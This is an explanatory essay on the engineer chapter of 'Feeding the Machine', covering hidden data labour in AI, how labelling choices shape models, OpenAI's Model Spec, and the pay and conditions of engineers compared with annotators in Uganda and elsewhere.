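# Machine learning engineers in "Feeding the Machine" by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant

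## The book, its authors and how they studied AI work

In *Feeding the Machine* (2024), James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant describe the artificial intelligence industry through the people who work in it. The subtitle, *The Hidden Human Labour Powering AI*, refers to work that customers never see, much of it badly paid. The second of the book's seven main portraits is of Li, a machine learning engineer at a technology company in London. Machine learning engineers design, train and adjust AI models, usually as well-paid employees of the companies that build them, so it is not obvious how they fit into an account of hidden and exploited labour.

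Canongate published the British edition of *Feeding the Machine* (2024) on 18 July 2024. Bloomsbury's American edition followed on 6 August, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online (2024). The book has been translated into Chinese, German, Korean, Russian, Italian and Spanish.

The book's opening chapter, "The extraction machine", begins with Mercy, a content moderator in Kenya. Each of the seven chapters that follow starts from one person. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site that reviewed the book, lists them: Anita, an annotator in Uganda who labels images to train driverless cars; Li; Einar, a data centre technician in Iceland; Laura, an Irish voice artist whose recordings went into AI models without her consent; Alex, an Amazon warehouse worker in Coventry; Tyler, a venture capital investor in Silicon Valley; and Paul, who organises moderators and annotators in Africa.

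The authors use each person's story to introduce a wider theme. The annotator's chapter covers the outsourcing of data work to poorer countries, the technician's covers the water and electricity that data centres use, and the engineer's covers the biases that a workforce lacking diversity can build into a model. An eighth chapter, "Rewiring the machine", sets out the proposals. Seaton (2026) counts five of them in *James Muldoon, Mark Graham, and Callum Cant*, a chapter-by-chapter review: workers organising across borders and job levels, pressure from consumers, regulation and global agreements, worker-run industries, and a different form of capitalism.

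### The authors and Fairwork

Canongate's *Mark Graham* page lists Graham as Professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, Muldoon as Reader in Management at the University of Essex and a research associate at Oxford, and Cant as Senior Lecturer at Essex's business school. Ethics Unwrapped mistakenly describes two of them as professors at Oxford and one at Essex. Cant had also spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford institute, according to the University of Essex's *Dr Callum Cant* page, which may explain the error.

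Muldoon and Cant appear to have moved since, though Essex still has staff pages for both. Regent's University London's *James Muldoon* page lists Muldoon as Assistant Professor in Business Technology and Artificial Intelligence. The *About* page of Cant's site, Strategy of Refusal, describes him as an organiser for the National Education Union, a British union for school staff. Graham remains at Oxford, where he also leads Fairwork, according to the university's *Professor Mark Graham* page.

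All three worked together on Fairwork, a project whose researchers score companies out of ten on five principles, which set minimum standards for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only after the first. Fairwork gives a point only when it finds clear evidence, so a missing point can mean either bad practice or a lack of evidence. In *The Hidden Human Cost of AI*, an interview for the Oxford Internet Institute, Graham (2024) said Fairwork had scored almost 700 companies in 38 countries.

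The scores are meant to change what companies do. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, an academic paper on the AI supply chain, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) call this "action research". The researchers show managers what they have found, managers can promise changes, and those changes can raise the score. The authors therefore came to the book as campaigners as well as scholars, and Cant also had a background in workers' journalism and had studied courier strikes. This helps explain which workers they went to see, though it doesn't make their evidence wrong.

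Fairwork had to change its method to study AI, for reasons Graham explained to NU-Q Views, a publication of Northwestern University in Qatar. A ride-hailing service such as Uber connects customers and drivers through the same app, so a researcher can easily find the drivers. An AI product depends on a production network, the firms and workers across countries whose work goes into the product, and outsiders mostly can't see who belongs to it. Fairwork therefore now approaches the lead firm, the company at the head of the network whose brand the customer knows, and offers certification in return for access to its suppliers. According to Fairwork (2026), auditors map the supply chain, read contracts and interview workers, then draw up a plan to fix the problems they find. The company carries out the plan, and a follow-up audit takes place one or two years later.

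Graham argues for putting pressure on the brands because, if regulation raises costs in Kenya, the jobs can move to India, and from there to the Philippines. A government in a poor country may feel it has to choose between bad jobs and none. Companies at the top of the network have more freedom to act, and so do regulators in the rich countries where their customers live. He cites the campaign against clothing sweatshops as a precedent. It shifted attention from the factories to the brands, though he concedes that it did not get rid of sweatshops.

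### What the fieldwork covered

The book began with a visit to one company. Graham told NU-Q Views that Fairwork tried out its scoring on a Kenyan firm that marketed its services as ethical AI. Workers there were in tears, and he and his two colleagues decided that an academic report would not be enough.

He did not name the firm in that interview, but the description fits Sama, the subject of Fairwork's first report on AI. Sama is a business process outsourcing (BPO) company whose staff, mostly in Kenya and Uganda, do data work for AI companies. Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) report in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* that Sama itself asked for the assessment. The team spent two weeks in East Africa in April and May 2023, visited three of the company's centres and held 46 interviews in all. At first Sama appeared to meet none of the standards. After the company made 24 changes, Fairwork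 gave it five points out of ten.

Sama refused the researchers access to its sites for a second assessment, so they found 32 workers by other routes. Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that the company had carried out seven of its earlier commitments, and cut its score to three.

Canongate describes a much larger base of research for the book, with hundreds of interviews and thousands of hours of fieldwork over more than a decade. The Sama visit took place little more than a year before publication, so most of that decade came before anyone had the idea for the book. Much of this research appears to be Graham's own. He had studied the global market for digital labour since 2009, when the first undersea internet cables reached Kenya, and he names three earlier books as background, on digital work in Africa, the gig economy and unequal access to digital information. The warehouse chapter probably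 also draws on a separate study, since Fairwork's other AI case in 2023 was Amazon in the UK.

The University of Essex's *Dr James Muldoon* page lists articles on data annotation, food couriers, microworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and childcare platforms. Cant's list covers similar subjects, but neither includes a title about engineers. The authors may well have interviewed several engineers, but Canongate does not break down its totals by occupation. Readers can compare what the authors write about annotators with a published study with a stated method, though even that study did not aim for a representative sample. For Li, they have only the portrait and what the authors build around it.

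### Why they looked beyond Silicon Valley

DeNoma's short review of the American edition, also titled *Feeding the Machine*, quotes the authors' aim of offering "snapshots" that go beyond "the narrow picture of Silicon Valley". Of the people the book profiles, only Tyler, the investor, works in Silicon Valley.

Their main reason is that the rest of the network is hard to see. Graham compares AI with coffee and shoes. People who buy either have at least a rough idea of the plantation or sweatshop behind it, but very few can picture the worker behind a chatbot. Non-disclosure agreements between the firms make this worse. An annotation company may get an order to label ten million images in a certain way by a certain date and never learn what product they are for.

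The people inside the network can't see one another either, though DeNoma notes that the authors stress that one person's actions can have drastic consequences for someone else. An engineer in London can change a task and never meet the people in Gulu or Nairobi who will have to do it. The book covers the engineer and these workers in successive chapters, which lets readers see both sides.

### How a model gets made

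A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from examples, while an ordinary program follows rules that someone has written. Making a model takes roughly six steps, and different people do different steps.

1. Collect data. For a driverless car this means hours of camera footage; for a chatbot, an enormous quantity of text. Engineers decide what to gather and write the software that gathers it, and data workers may do some of the collecting by hand. The material itself comes from everyone who ever wrote, drew or recorded it, Laura included.

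2. Label it. Annotators mark what each item contains, so that a model can learn, in Graham's example, to tell a traffic light from a street sign. They follow labelling guidelines, the written instructions that say how to treat each item, and these come from the client. Chatbots are a partial exception. In their first and longest round of training they learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which needs no labels, and annotators' work matters more afterwards.

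3. Train the model. Engineers choose its design and start the run. Inside the model are a great many adjustable numbers. The training software feeds in an example, compares the model's guess with the right answer, shifts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this on a vast scale. The work happens on specialised chips in data centres, which technicians like Einar install and repair.

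4. Rate the outputs. People read the model's answers, or check its labels, and judge how good they are. Seaton describes engineers doing this in the chapter about Li. Outsourced workers do it as well: Sama's staff validate data and evaluate models besides annotating. Developers also use other AI models for part of the rating.

5. Adjust. Engineers use the ratings to train the model further. They may also change the data or rewrite the guidelines, which sends work back to the annotators.

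6. Release it. Managers decide when the model is ready, and engineers put it into a product. Data workers often go on checking its results after that, and what they find can start the cycle again.

Muldoon, Graham and Cant call the data workers' share of this work "AI data work", which covers preparing datasets and checking what models produce. They cite a 2019 estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that such work takes up around 80 per cent of the time in an AI project. The estimate predates the chatbot boom and measures only time, not cost or how much each task adds to the finished model. Even so, it makes it hard to regard labelling as a minor part of AI development.

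### The extraction machine

"Feeding the Machine" describes AI as an "extraction machine" that takes in labour, knowledge and natural resources and turns them into profit for a few owners. Annotators and warehouse staff supply labour, and writers and artists supply knowledge, mostly without agreeing to. Data centres and chips use water, electricity and minerals, and owning that equipment gives the largest companies what the authors call infrastructural power. In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, they write that the machine's purpose is to "enrich tech company shareholders" and to concentrate power in a narrow elite.

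They contrast this with the more familiar picture of AI as a technology that learns by itself and runs without people. Graham holds the companies partly responsible for that picture, because they would rather be seen as inventors than as the owners of "vast digital sweatshops". The authors also deny that the arrangement is new. In a sentence that DeNoma quotes, they say that the ways of producing AI "closely resemble previous industrial formations of control and exploitation of labour".

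The phrase combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI depends on a great deal of human work. The six steps confirm this, and even someone who thought the industry perfectly fair could accept it. The second is that owners gain at the workers' expense. That claim concerns wages, bargaining power and ownership, so showing that annotators exist does not settle it. Ethics Unwrapped, though impressed by the book's detail, suspects that many readers will find it "a bit of an overwrought attack on the excesses of capitalism", a criticism that applies only to the second claim.

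Engineers are a harder case for the second claim than anyone else in the book except Tyler, the investor. The authors list "coding software" with annotating datasets and repairing servers as labour without which AI would stop, so they do count engineers among those who feed the machine. They add that the machine uses workers differently depending on their position. Ethics Unwrapped takes them to mean that everyone in the book except Tyler is exploited, because the others have little control over what they contribute. Anita's low pay would support the charge of exploitation even without that argument, but for a well-paid engineer the charge depends entirely on how much control someone like Li has over a model.

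## The engineer's portrait: Li and the judgements built into a model

The second chapter, "The Engineer", moves from Uganda to what Seaton describes as "much nicer premises in London". The publishers do not appear to have released an extract, so this section relies on reviewers, who focused on different parts of the chapter.

Li trains models for a technology company, and she worries about how little guidance her employer gives on sensitive subjects. Publishers Weekly's review of "Feeding the Machine" includes an example: "Should a particular event be described as a genocide?" Without guidance, the decision falls to data annotators, many of them badly paid. A Goodreads reviewer mentions a second example, whether the term "far east" is appropriate. Cambridge Forum, announcing a talk on the book, adds that the engineer was under pressure to deliver an imperfect product.

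Managers watch and direct many of the workers in the book very closely. Li would like more direction than she gets.

### How a missing rule becomes an answer

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Intent is hard to prove, so people often disagree about when the word applies. An annotator can look up an international tribunal's convictions for Rwanda in 1994. The killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 is harder to label. Most historians and more than thirty governments call it genocide, but Turkey rejects the term.

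Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer questions about the Ottoman Empire's mass killing of Armenians. Whoever writes the labelling guidelines can tell annotators to prefer answers that use the word "genocide", to prefer answers that report the dispute over the word, or to pass such questions to a specialist. If the guidelines don't mention the subject, the annotators have to decide for themselves which answers to prefer.

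An annotator then sees a question and two possible answers, one of which uses the word "genocide". In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli (2025) reposted a newspaper report in which a woman who rated answers for Google's Gemini models describes this kind of task. She picked the answer that better fitted the guidelines and marked any violations. Where the guidelines don't help, an annotator has to rely on what she learned at school, what she can find in a few minutes, or a guess at what the client wants, so annotators in Istanbul and Yerevan might well choose different answers.

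Next, the company turns many such choices into training data. In a common method, engineers use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives higher scores to the answers annotators prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start, its odds of giving the majority's answer should end up at

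(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of annotators who preferred that answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Say 70 per cent of them preferred it. With β at 1, the chatbot gives that answer 70 per cent of the time. With β at 0.2, it does so almost 99 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates the formula, but a clear majority among annotators can become near-unanimity in the product. Engineers set β for general reasons, and probably none of them is thinking about Armenia.

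The user sees a fluent answer and has no way of knowing that three annotators in ten would have preferred another.

Li's account may, however, overstate the annotators' influence. If most of the text in a chatbot's first round of training calls the killings genocide, the chatbot will tend to do the same, and perhaps few annotators will see a question on the subject. Engineers can also add a standing instruction after training that overrides both the text and the annotators' choices. Without such an instruction, the answer depends on both, and the company may not know how much each contributed.

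### Whether a model can be neutral

Muldoon, Graham and Cant use such cases to argue that models cannot be neutral. In a passage that Kirkus quotes in its review of the book, they write that "the technology capitalism develops isn't neutral" and resembles the system that produced it.

Part of their case concerns data. The Goodreads reviewer recalls a system that sorted job applications and favoured men because of its training data. This sounds like a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned, which Reuters reported on in 2018. Amazon had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A system trained on past hiring learns to imitate it, including any unfairness. Amazon's engineers noticed the fault and corrected for particular words, but they couldn't be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways.

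The hiring tool and the genocide question support the argument to different degrees. No wording about the Armenians is neutral, because both using and omitting the word "genocide" favour a side. Engineers can measure and reduce a hiring tool's preference for men, but somebody still has to decide what counts as fair. If one group defaults on loans more often than another, an imperfect credit score cannot indicate the same risk in both groups and also wrongly refuse and wrongly approve applicants at the same rates in each. This is a mathematical result, and more data won't change it. It supports the chapter's further point, which Seaton reports, that using AI to make decisions in welfare, health and policing does not necessarily make them fairer or more objective.

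Muldoon, Graham and Cant also blame the make-up of the workforce. In Seaton's summary, they claim that staff are mostly "white, young, male, and American" and that their similarity reinforces bias. This description can only fit part of the workforce, since Li is a woman in London and many of the annotators making the decisions she worries about live in Africa. The annotators already bring a variety of backgrounds, but that isn't enough because they work to guidelines that somebody else wrote. A company could hire far more varied staff and see little change if the same few people kept writing the rules.

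In an experiment reported in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's performance in mathematics. Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased data, and the researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased programs. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups made them more accurate. A more varied staff might therefore improve a model if the company combines their judgements, but hiring a few different people would do little by itself. Unlike the mathematics predictions, though, Li's question may not have a correct answer to measure against.

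The last part of the argument is that speed takes priority over ethics. Li's account of pressure resembles a complaint in the report that Casilli reposted. In May 2023 a contract worker for Appen, a data company, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". The pressure is easy to believe because the engineer and the contractor both described it from different levels of the industry. Its effect on the models is less certain. Every model has faults when it goes on sale, and showing that haste caused them would require knowing what the company had found beforehand and how long a repair would have taken.

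### Published rules for model behaviour

Some companies now publish rules of the kind Li wanted. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024, two months before the British edition of the book. The 2025 version came closer to her question. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI to "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda" from that version.

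This would have ruled out one easy option, having the chatbot decline to answer the genocide question. Li and the annotators would still have had to decide which word to use.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explained that more capable and widely used systems need a clear public framework. That October, the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

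Li seems to have wanted her employer to say what to do about sensitive topics. OpenAI is thus trying to solve her problem differently, by training a model that can work out an answer when nobody has said. The new values give some help on the Armenians. Honesty, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, includes being truthful about uncertainty, and respect for human agency means helping people to understand and choose for themselves. Both seem to favour an answer that sets out the evidence and says who disputes the term. But care includes following relevant social norms, which differ between Turkey and Armenia.

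In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec solid, but objects that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so neither a model nor a reader learns from them what to do in a difficult case. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that the company is exploring new ways to train them.

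It is unclear whether any of this reaches annotators. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries for a model under the Spec, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. Annotators are not part of that arrangement. The Spec can affect their choices only if somebody turns its principles into labelling guidelines and gives annotators time to apply them. The woman rating Gemini had guidelines, so at least some raters don't rely entirely on their own judgement. But *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the trade union CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, includes complaints of "unclear evaluation metrics" and "inadequate training". Annotators who don't know what product their work is for must also find borderline cases hard to judge.

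A direct test would be to compare a company's published rules with the instructions its annotators receive, which researchers can sometimes obtain. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, studied annotation instructions and interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela. Until somebody makes that comparison for a company like OpenAI, the Spec is good evidence of what managers want but not of what annotators do.

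### Present and future risks

OpenAI justifies its Spec partly by what more capable models may do, while Muldoon, Graham and Cant concentrate on what the industry does now. Graham complained in 2024 that much of the discussion had been about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, when "the real risks of AI are already right here in the present". The podcast Keen On America similarly divides critics into those who see AI as an existential threat and those who think it compounds existing injustices, and it puts Muldoon in the second group.

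Graham is right that the present harms are real, but that doesn't make the future ones unreal, and people who work on AI safety have a good reply. Adam Bales, an Oxford philosopher who studies how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, explains that people who model risks look for failures plausible enough to be worth exploring or preventing, rather than asking what is inevitable. By that standard, a catastrophe can deserve attention before it has begun, and even if it is unlikely, because there would be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards.

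Graham is not well placed to reject this, because his own views give him reason to want safety research. He told NU-Q Views that he would never say AI cannot reach human levels of thinking, and he expects it to lead to "unpredictable, fascinating, and terrifying places" within a decade or two.

His position is stronger as a claim about priorities. Regulators have limited time, and data workers are suffering now. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a similar position, acknowledging long-term risks but objecting when superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need governing. Many researchers seem to have similar priorities. In a survey reported in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. More named the control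 or alignment of future systems, and many more named how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. But because the survey asked about their greatest worry, a researcher could think catastrophe quite possible and still name something else.

Li's complaint fits both sides of this dispute. Safety researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting a model to act as people intend, including in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. A company that leaves the genocide question to whichever annotator gets it already has a small version of that problem. In a chatbot, this carelessness may produce a bad answer about history, but it would matter much more in a system that acted with little supervision.

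### What one portrait can show

Li may be a composite of several people. Seaton and Publishers Weekly both call the stories "real-life", but Cambridge Forum's notice for Muldoon's talk refers to "different composite characters". The notice is not wholly reliable, since it places all three authors at Oxford and then correctly gives Muldoon's post at Essex. Still, it was advertising a talk by one of the authors, and journalists and ethnographers often use composites to protect the people they interview.

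If Li is a composite, readers cannot assume that the same engineer raised the genocide question and felt the pressure to deliver, or that both happened at one company. The portrait would still be useful, because it shows how a decision can pass from managers to annotators without anyone intending it, and the technical steps work as described whoever Li is. It cannot show how many engineers share her worry or how many employers give better guidance. Seaton calls each central figure "representative", which a portrait cannot establish.

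The portrait is also short. One Goodreads reviewer describes the chapter as "a short look at what the engineers are experiencing", and another, who gave up halfway through the book, found its portraits "glancing at best". Reviewers report Li's worry without her employer's side. Her employer might have had guidelines that she thought too vague, or might have left the question open on purpose because it sold to customers in countries that disagree. Asking engineers at several companies what guidance they receive and what they pass on to annotators would be a better way to find out how common her situation is than adding more portraits.

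## Engineers and outsourced data workers compared

Anita works in Gulu, a city of about 200,000 people in northern Uganda. She spends long shifts marking traffic lights, faces and other objects in images. "Feeding the Machine" puts her pay at the equivalent of $1.16 an hour.

Job adverts give some idea of what an engineer like Li earns. IT Jobs Watch's *Machine Learning Engineer Jobs in London* (2025) gives a median salary of £70,000 for the six months to May 2024, just before the book came out, and £97,500 for the same months a year later. Those medians come from only 11 and 18 salaries, so the jump may mean little. Payscale's *Average Machine Learning Engineer with Machine Learning Skills Salary in London, England* (2026) gives an average of £60,000 before bonuses. A few companies pay far more. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, an advert for a London post, offers between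 £260,000 and £630,000 a year.

At 37.5 hours a week, £70,000 a year is about £36 an hour, roughly forty times Anita's wage. But living costs are lower in Gulu. Sama, which has a centre there and may be her employer, calculated that in 2022 a worker in the city needed about $220 a month to give a family a decent standard of living. Anita would make about $226 in a month of nine-hour days. In their study of Sama, Muldoon and colleagues found that Ugandan staff on the lowest pay scale had base pay of between $167 and $215 a month, so she may have earned slightly more than many of her colleagues. One worker told them that a whole month's salary went on repaying loans.

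By local standards these were good jobs. The same study cites a three-year randomised trial in which people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40 per cent more on average than those who did not. According to the German broadcaster DW, Sama opened in Gulu in 2012, in a region where a civil war had lasted more than twenty years and many aid organisations had left. Anita may be better off than her neighbours, though she earns a fortieth of what an engineer on the same product earns.

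### Security, control and prospects

Most of the Sama workers in the study had contracts of one or three months. When a project shrank, the company put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for another project, sometimes for months. Managers said that about 1,000 people might be on the bench at any time, another 2,000 were trained and ready, and around 40,000 applications were on file.

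In the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024), Graham calls such jobs "relatively footloose and standardised", so annotators can also lose them when a client moves the work abroad. Engineers can lose their jobs too, and IT Jobs Watch counted 21 London adverts for permanent machine learning engineers in the six months to May 2025, down from 52 two years earlier. But a permanent employee in Britain gets notice and, after two years, redundancy pay, whereas an employer can let a one-month contract run out without dismissing anyone.

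Sama's software recorded whether each annotator was working, "idle" or "out of focus", which meant looking at another website. Annotators had an hour of breaks a day, including toilet visits. Those who missed their targets might have to stay late without pay, or come in for five or six unpaid hours on a Saturday. In its advert, by contrast, Anthropic asks staff to be in the office at least a quarter of the time and to lead small research projects independently. The job may differ from what the advert promises, but a company competing for engineers could hardly offer them Sama's terms.

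Anita's conditions may have improved since the research for "Feeding the Machine". In late 2023 Sama agreed to make twelve-month contracts standard, pay the living wage before bonuses and stop using screen-monitoring software, although Fairwork could not later confirm all of its commitments.

Education does not explain the gap in prospects. Of the 46 people the researchers interviewed, including managers, 30 had a degree. In Gulu, almost everyone they spoke to had one, and some managers preferred to hire graduates because graduates learned the work faster. Posada describes a similar case in Venezuela, where a computer science teacher labelled warehouse items online while his children labelled roads.

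Engineers' experience gives them more job options than data workers' experience does. Nineteen of the 21 London adverts asked for Python, a widely used programming language. Anita's experience is in labelling images, and several Sama workers thought only another annotation firm would value such experience. Others believed their office and communication skills would help them elsewhere, but they could find few jobs to apply for. An accurate annotator could become a quality analyst, checking other people's labels for slightly more pay.

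### Knowledge and credit

Li knows what her model is for, whereas the ten data workers in China and Australia interviewed in Yang's *An AI job boom?* (2026) often could not tell which company their work was for. They also did not know whether a person or an AI agent was checking it.

One of Yang's interviewees said, "We do the manual work so that they get the credit for the ..." Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five labelling platforms from her home in Colombia, told AFP that data workers are "like ghosts". She earns between five and 25 US cents a task.

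Some engineers get little public credit. Researchers put their names on papers, but customers are unlikely to have heard of an engineer on a product team. She can still tell her next employer which product she worked on. An annotator may not be able to do this if she has signed a non-disclosure agreement or never learned the client's name.

### What the typology paper counts as data work

In *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (2024), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues exclude engineers from their definition of data work. They wanted a name for the hidden labour that makes the engineers' more visible work possible. Existing terms did not fit. "Microwork", for example, also covers filling in surveys and translating, and people tend to use it for small tasks on online platforms, which leaves out someone like Anita, who has an employer and a desk.

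The paper draws on the same 46 interviews with Sama workers and managers in Kenya and Uganda, and on older fieldwork. Sama arranged most of the interviews and held them in its own meeting rooms, so workers had reason to be careful about what they said. If anything, this makes their complaints more credible. The researchers also recruited current and former staff without the company's help and checked the accounts against each other.

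The paper's six types of institution come from a review of earlier research. The authors sorted them by whether the workers are employees or self-employed online, and by whether the organiser is a general contractor, a specialist in AI data or the AI company itself.

| Who organises the work | Self-employed people online | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| General contractor | Generalist platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk | Generalist BPO |
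| Specialist in AI data | AI data platform, such as Appen | AI data BPO, such as Sama |
| AI company itself | Internal platform, such as Microsoft's UHRS | In-house data team |

An AI company's in-house data labellers get to know the product and can talk to the engineers. But labelling takes many hours, and wages in Europe and the United States are high. If the company gives the work to its engineers, it also loses whatever they would otherwise have built. Many companies therefore combine in-house and outsourced labelling, for instance by having their own staff label a small pilot batch before sending the rest to a contractor.

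Some engineers therefore do data work themselves, so the definition separates occupations whose tasks overlap. An engineer who labels a pilot batch, for example, does the same work as Anita for forty times her pay.

### How an engineer's choices reach Uganda

Muldoon says the choices an engineer in London makes about training a model affect how people's work is organised in Uganda. The typology paper helps explain how.

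If an engineer decides that a driverless car needs to recognise the exact outline of a pedestrian, annotators who used to draw a rectangle round each person have to trace the edges, which takes longer. Clients also set accuracy targets. Every project at Sama had to reach at least 95 per cent, and some clients making driverless cars wanted 98 or 99. Managers pass the new instructions to the annotators, quality analysts check the labels, and the client can send back a batch that falls short. The researchers found that the higher targets put extra pressure on annotators and analysts.

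An annotator may come across a case the guidelines don't cover, such as a man pushing a bicycle when they mention only cyclists and pedestrians. A quality analyst can raise the case with the client, who then changes the instructions. Li's worry about missing guidance suggests that this does not always happen. It is harder on a platform, where scattered workers each send back their own tasks.

The engineer does not choose the length of Anita's contract, and managers at the engineer's company probably negotiate the price. Many of Sama's managers kept tight control of the work because they believed clients would demand it, while some of the better conditions existed because clients had asked for them. An engineer could make Anita's day easier with a clearer rule or a later deadline, but could not raise her wage without help from the people who control the budget.

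### The 80 per cent estimate

Muldoon and colleagues cite a 2019 Cognilytica report for the estimate that 80 per cent of time is spent on data work. Their reference leads to a copy on the website of CloudFactory, which sells data labelling and which the paper lists as a specialist BPO.

According to the summary of the report in CloudFactory's *Tips for Scaling Quality AI Data Labeling*, about 80 per cent of the time goes on gathering, cleaning, labelling and augmenting data, and the other 20 per cent on developing algorithms, training and tuning models, and putting them into use. A year later, Cognilytica's *AI Data Engineering Lifecycle Checklist* (2020) raised the figure to "over 80%" in most projects, based on "interactions with a large number of end-user enterprises". That sounds more like an informed impression than a measurement of hours worked.

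The number was already familiar by then. In a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, another labelling company, 60 per cent of data scientists said they spent the most time cleaning and organising data, and 19 per cent said they spent the most time collecting it. These add up to almost 80 per cent, but that is the share of data scientists who named those tasks, not the share of time the tasks take.

Engineers and data scientists, whom the paper's definition leaves out, do much of the gathering and cleaning, so even if the estimate is right, people like Anita do not necessarily do 80 per cent of the work. The estimate supports the claim that data takes more time than model design, but it does not show how that time is divided between engineers in London and data workers in Gulu.

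The percentage is a poor guide to today's language models. The paper warns that its account of the process comes mainly from computer vision, which trains models to interpret images, and would probably differ for language. Engineers collect and filter a chatbot's unlabelled text mostly with software, though the chatbot's later training still needs people. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, argues that even AI-generated data depends on people to check and refine it, but gives no newer percentage.

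### Eight hundred hours for one hour of driving

Muldoon also says that an hour of driving footage takes 800 hours to label. That would cost $928 at Anita's wage and almost £29,000 for an engineer on £36 an hour, a difference that is reason enough to outsource the work. The $928 covers only the annotator's wages, and the client also has to pay for managers, checks, offices and the contractor's profit.

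The ratio dates back to at least 2017, when Carol Reiley, a co-founder of the driverless car start-up Drive.ai, gave it in an interview with IEEE Spectrum. She used it to describe labelling at other companies, which she contrasted with Drive.ai's faster, partly automated method. Muldoon may have found the ratio elsewhere, but it began, or at least spread, as a competitor's description of a slow method she hoped to replace.

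Some annotation is slower still. RealClearBooks' *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023) describes a Nairobi annotator, Joe, who took eight hours to label several seconds of footage and earned about $10. At Muldoon's ratio, he would have labelled 36 seconds in that time. If Joe's clip lasted ten seconds, an hour of footage would take 2,880 hours. He had to mark every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in every frame and from every camera angle, so labelling time depends heavily on the number of cameras and the detail required.

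Software can also reduce the hours of labelling needed. Sama advertises that its tools make labelling two to four times as efficient, which would cut 800 hours to between 200 and 400. The driverless car company Motional described a dataset of 1,800 hours of driving that software had labelled entirely. At 800 hours of labelling per hour of driving, people would have needed 1.44 million hours, which would have cost about $1.7 million at wages like Anita's. The 800-hour figure is therefore believable for detailed labelling by hand, but it is not a general rule, even for cars.

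The ratio has no obvious equivalent for language models. Choosing the better of two short answers may take a few minutes, while writing a hard programming problem and a reliable way to check its solution may take days. The cost depends heavily on who can do the task, and for some tasks companies now need people with qualifications closer to Li's.

### Data workers in rich countries

Low-paid data work also exists in rich countries, though the contrast between Anita and Li suggests a divide between low-paid data workers in poor countries and well-paid engineers in rich ones. CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found a median wage of $15 an hour, about thirteen times Anita's. At 29 paid hours a week, that comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

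Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent of workers said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones would effectively earn less than $12 an hour. CWA and TechEquity conclude that Americans face conditions similar to those of data workers in poorer countries. The comparison is convincing on insecurity and lack of control, but much less so on pay. Both organisations also campaign on behalf of these workers, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to respond.

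Experts' pay fits the two-tier picture even less well. Yang found that people with a PhD or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour for specialised tasks, particularly if they lived in a rich country. Even the lower rate is about four times the hourly pay of a London engineer on £97,500 a year. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train models, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average.

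A doctor who judges a chatbot's diagnosis, a lawyer who corrects a contract it has drafted, and a programmer who writes problems for it to solve are all doing data work as the typology paper defines it. The paper says only that such work is "often" outsourced to low-paid workers. As models improve, fewer people can spot their mistakes. All ten of Yang's interviewees said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer.

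Highly paid platform workers lack an engineer's job security. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada argues that the terms of gig work are spreading "even to doctors and lawyers". The platform workers Yang describes have no formal contracts and are called on only when a suitable task comes up, so a programmer might earn more than Li one week and nothing the next.

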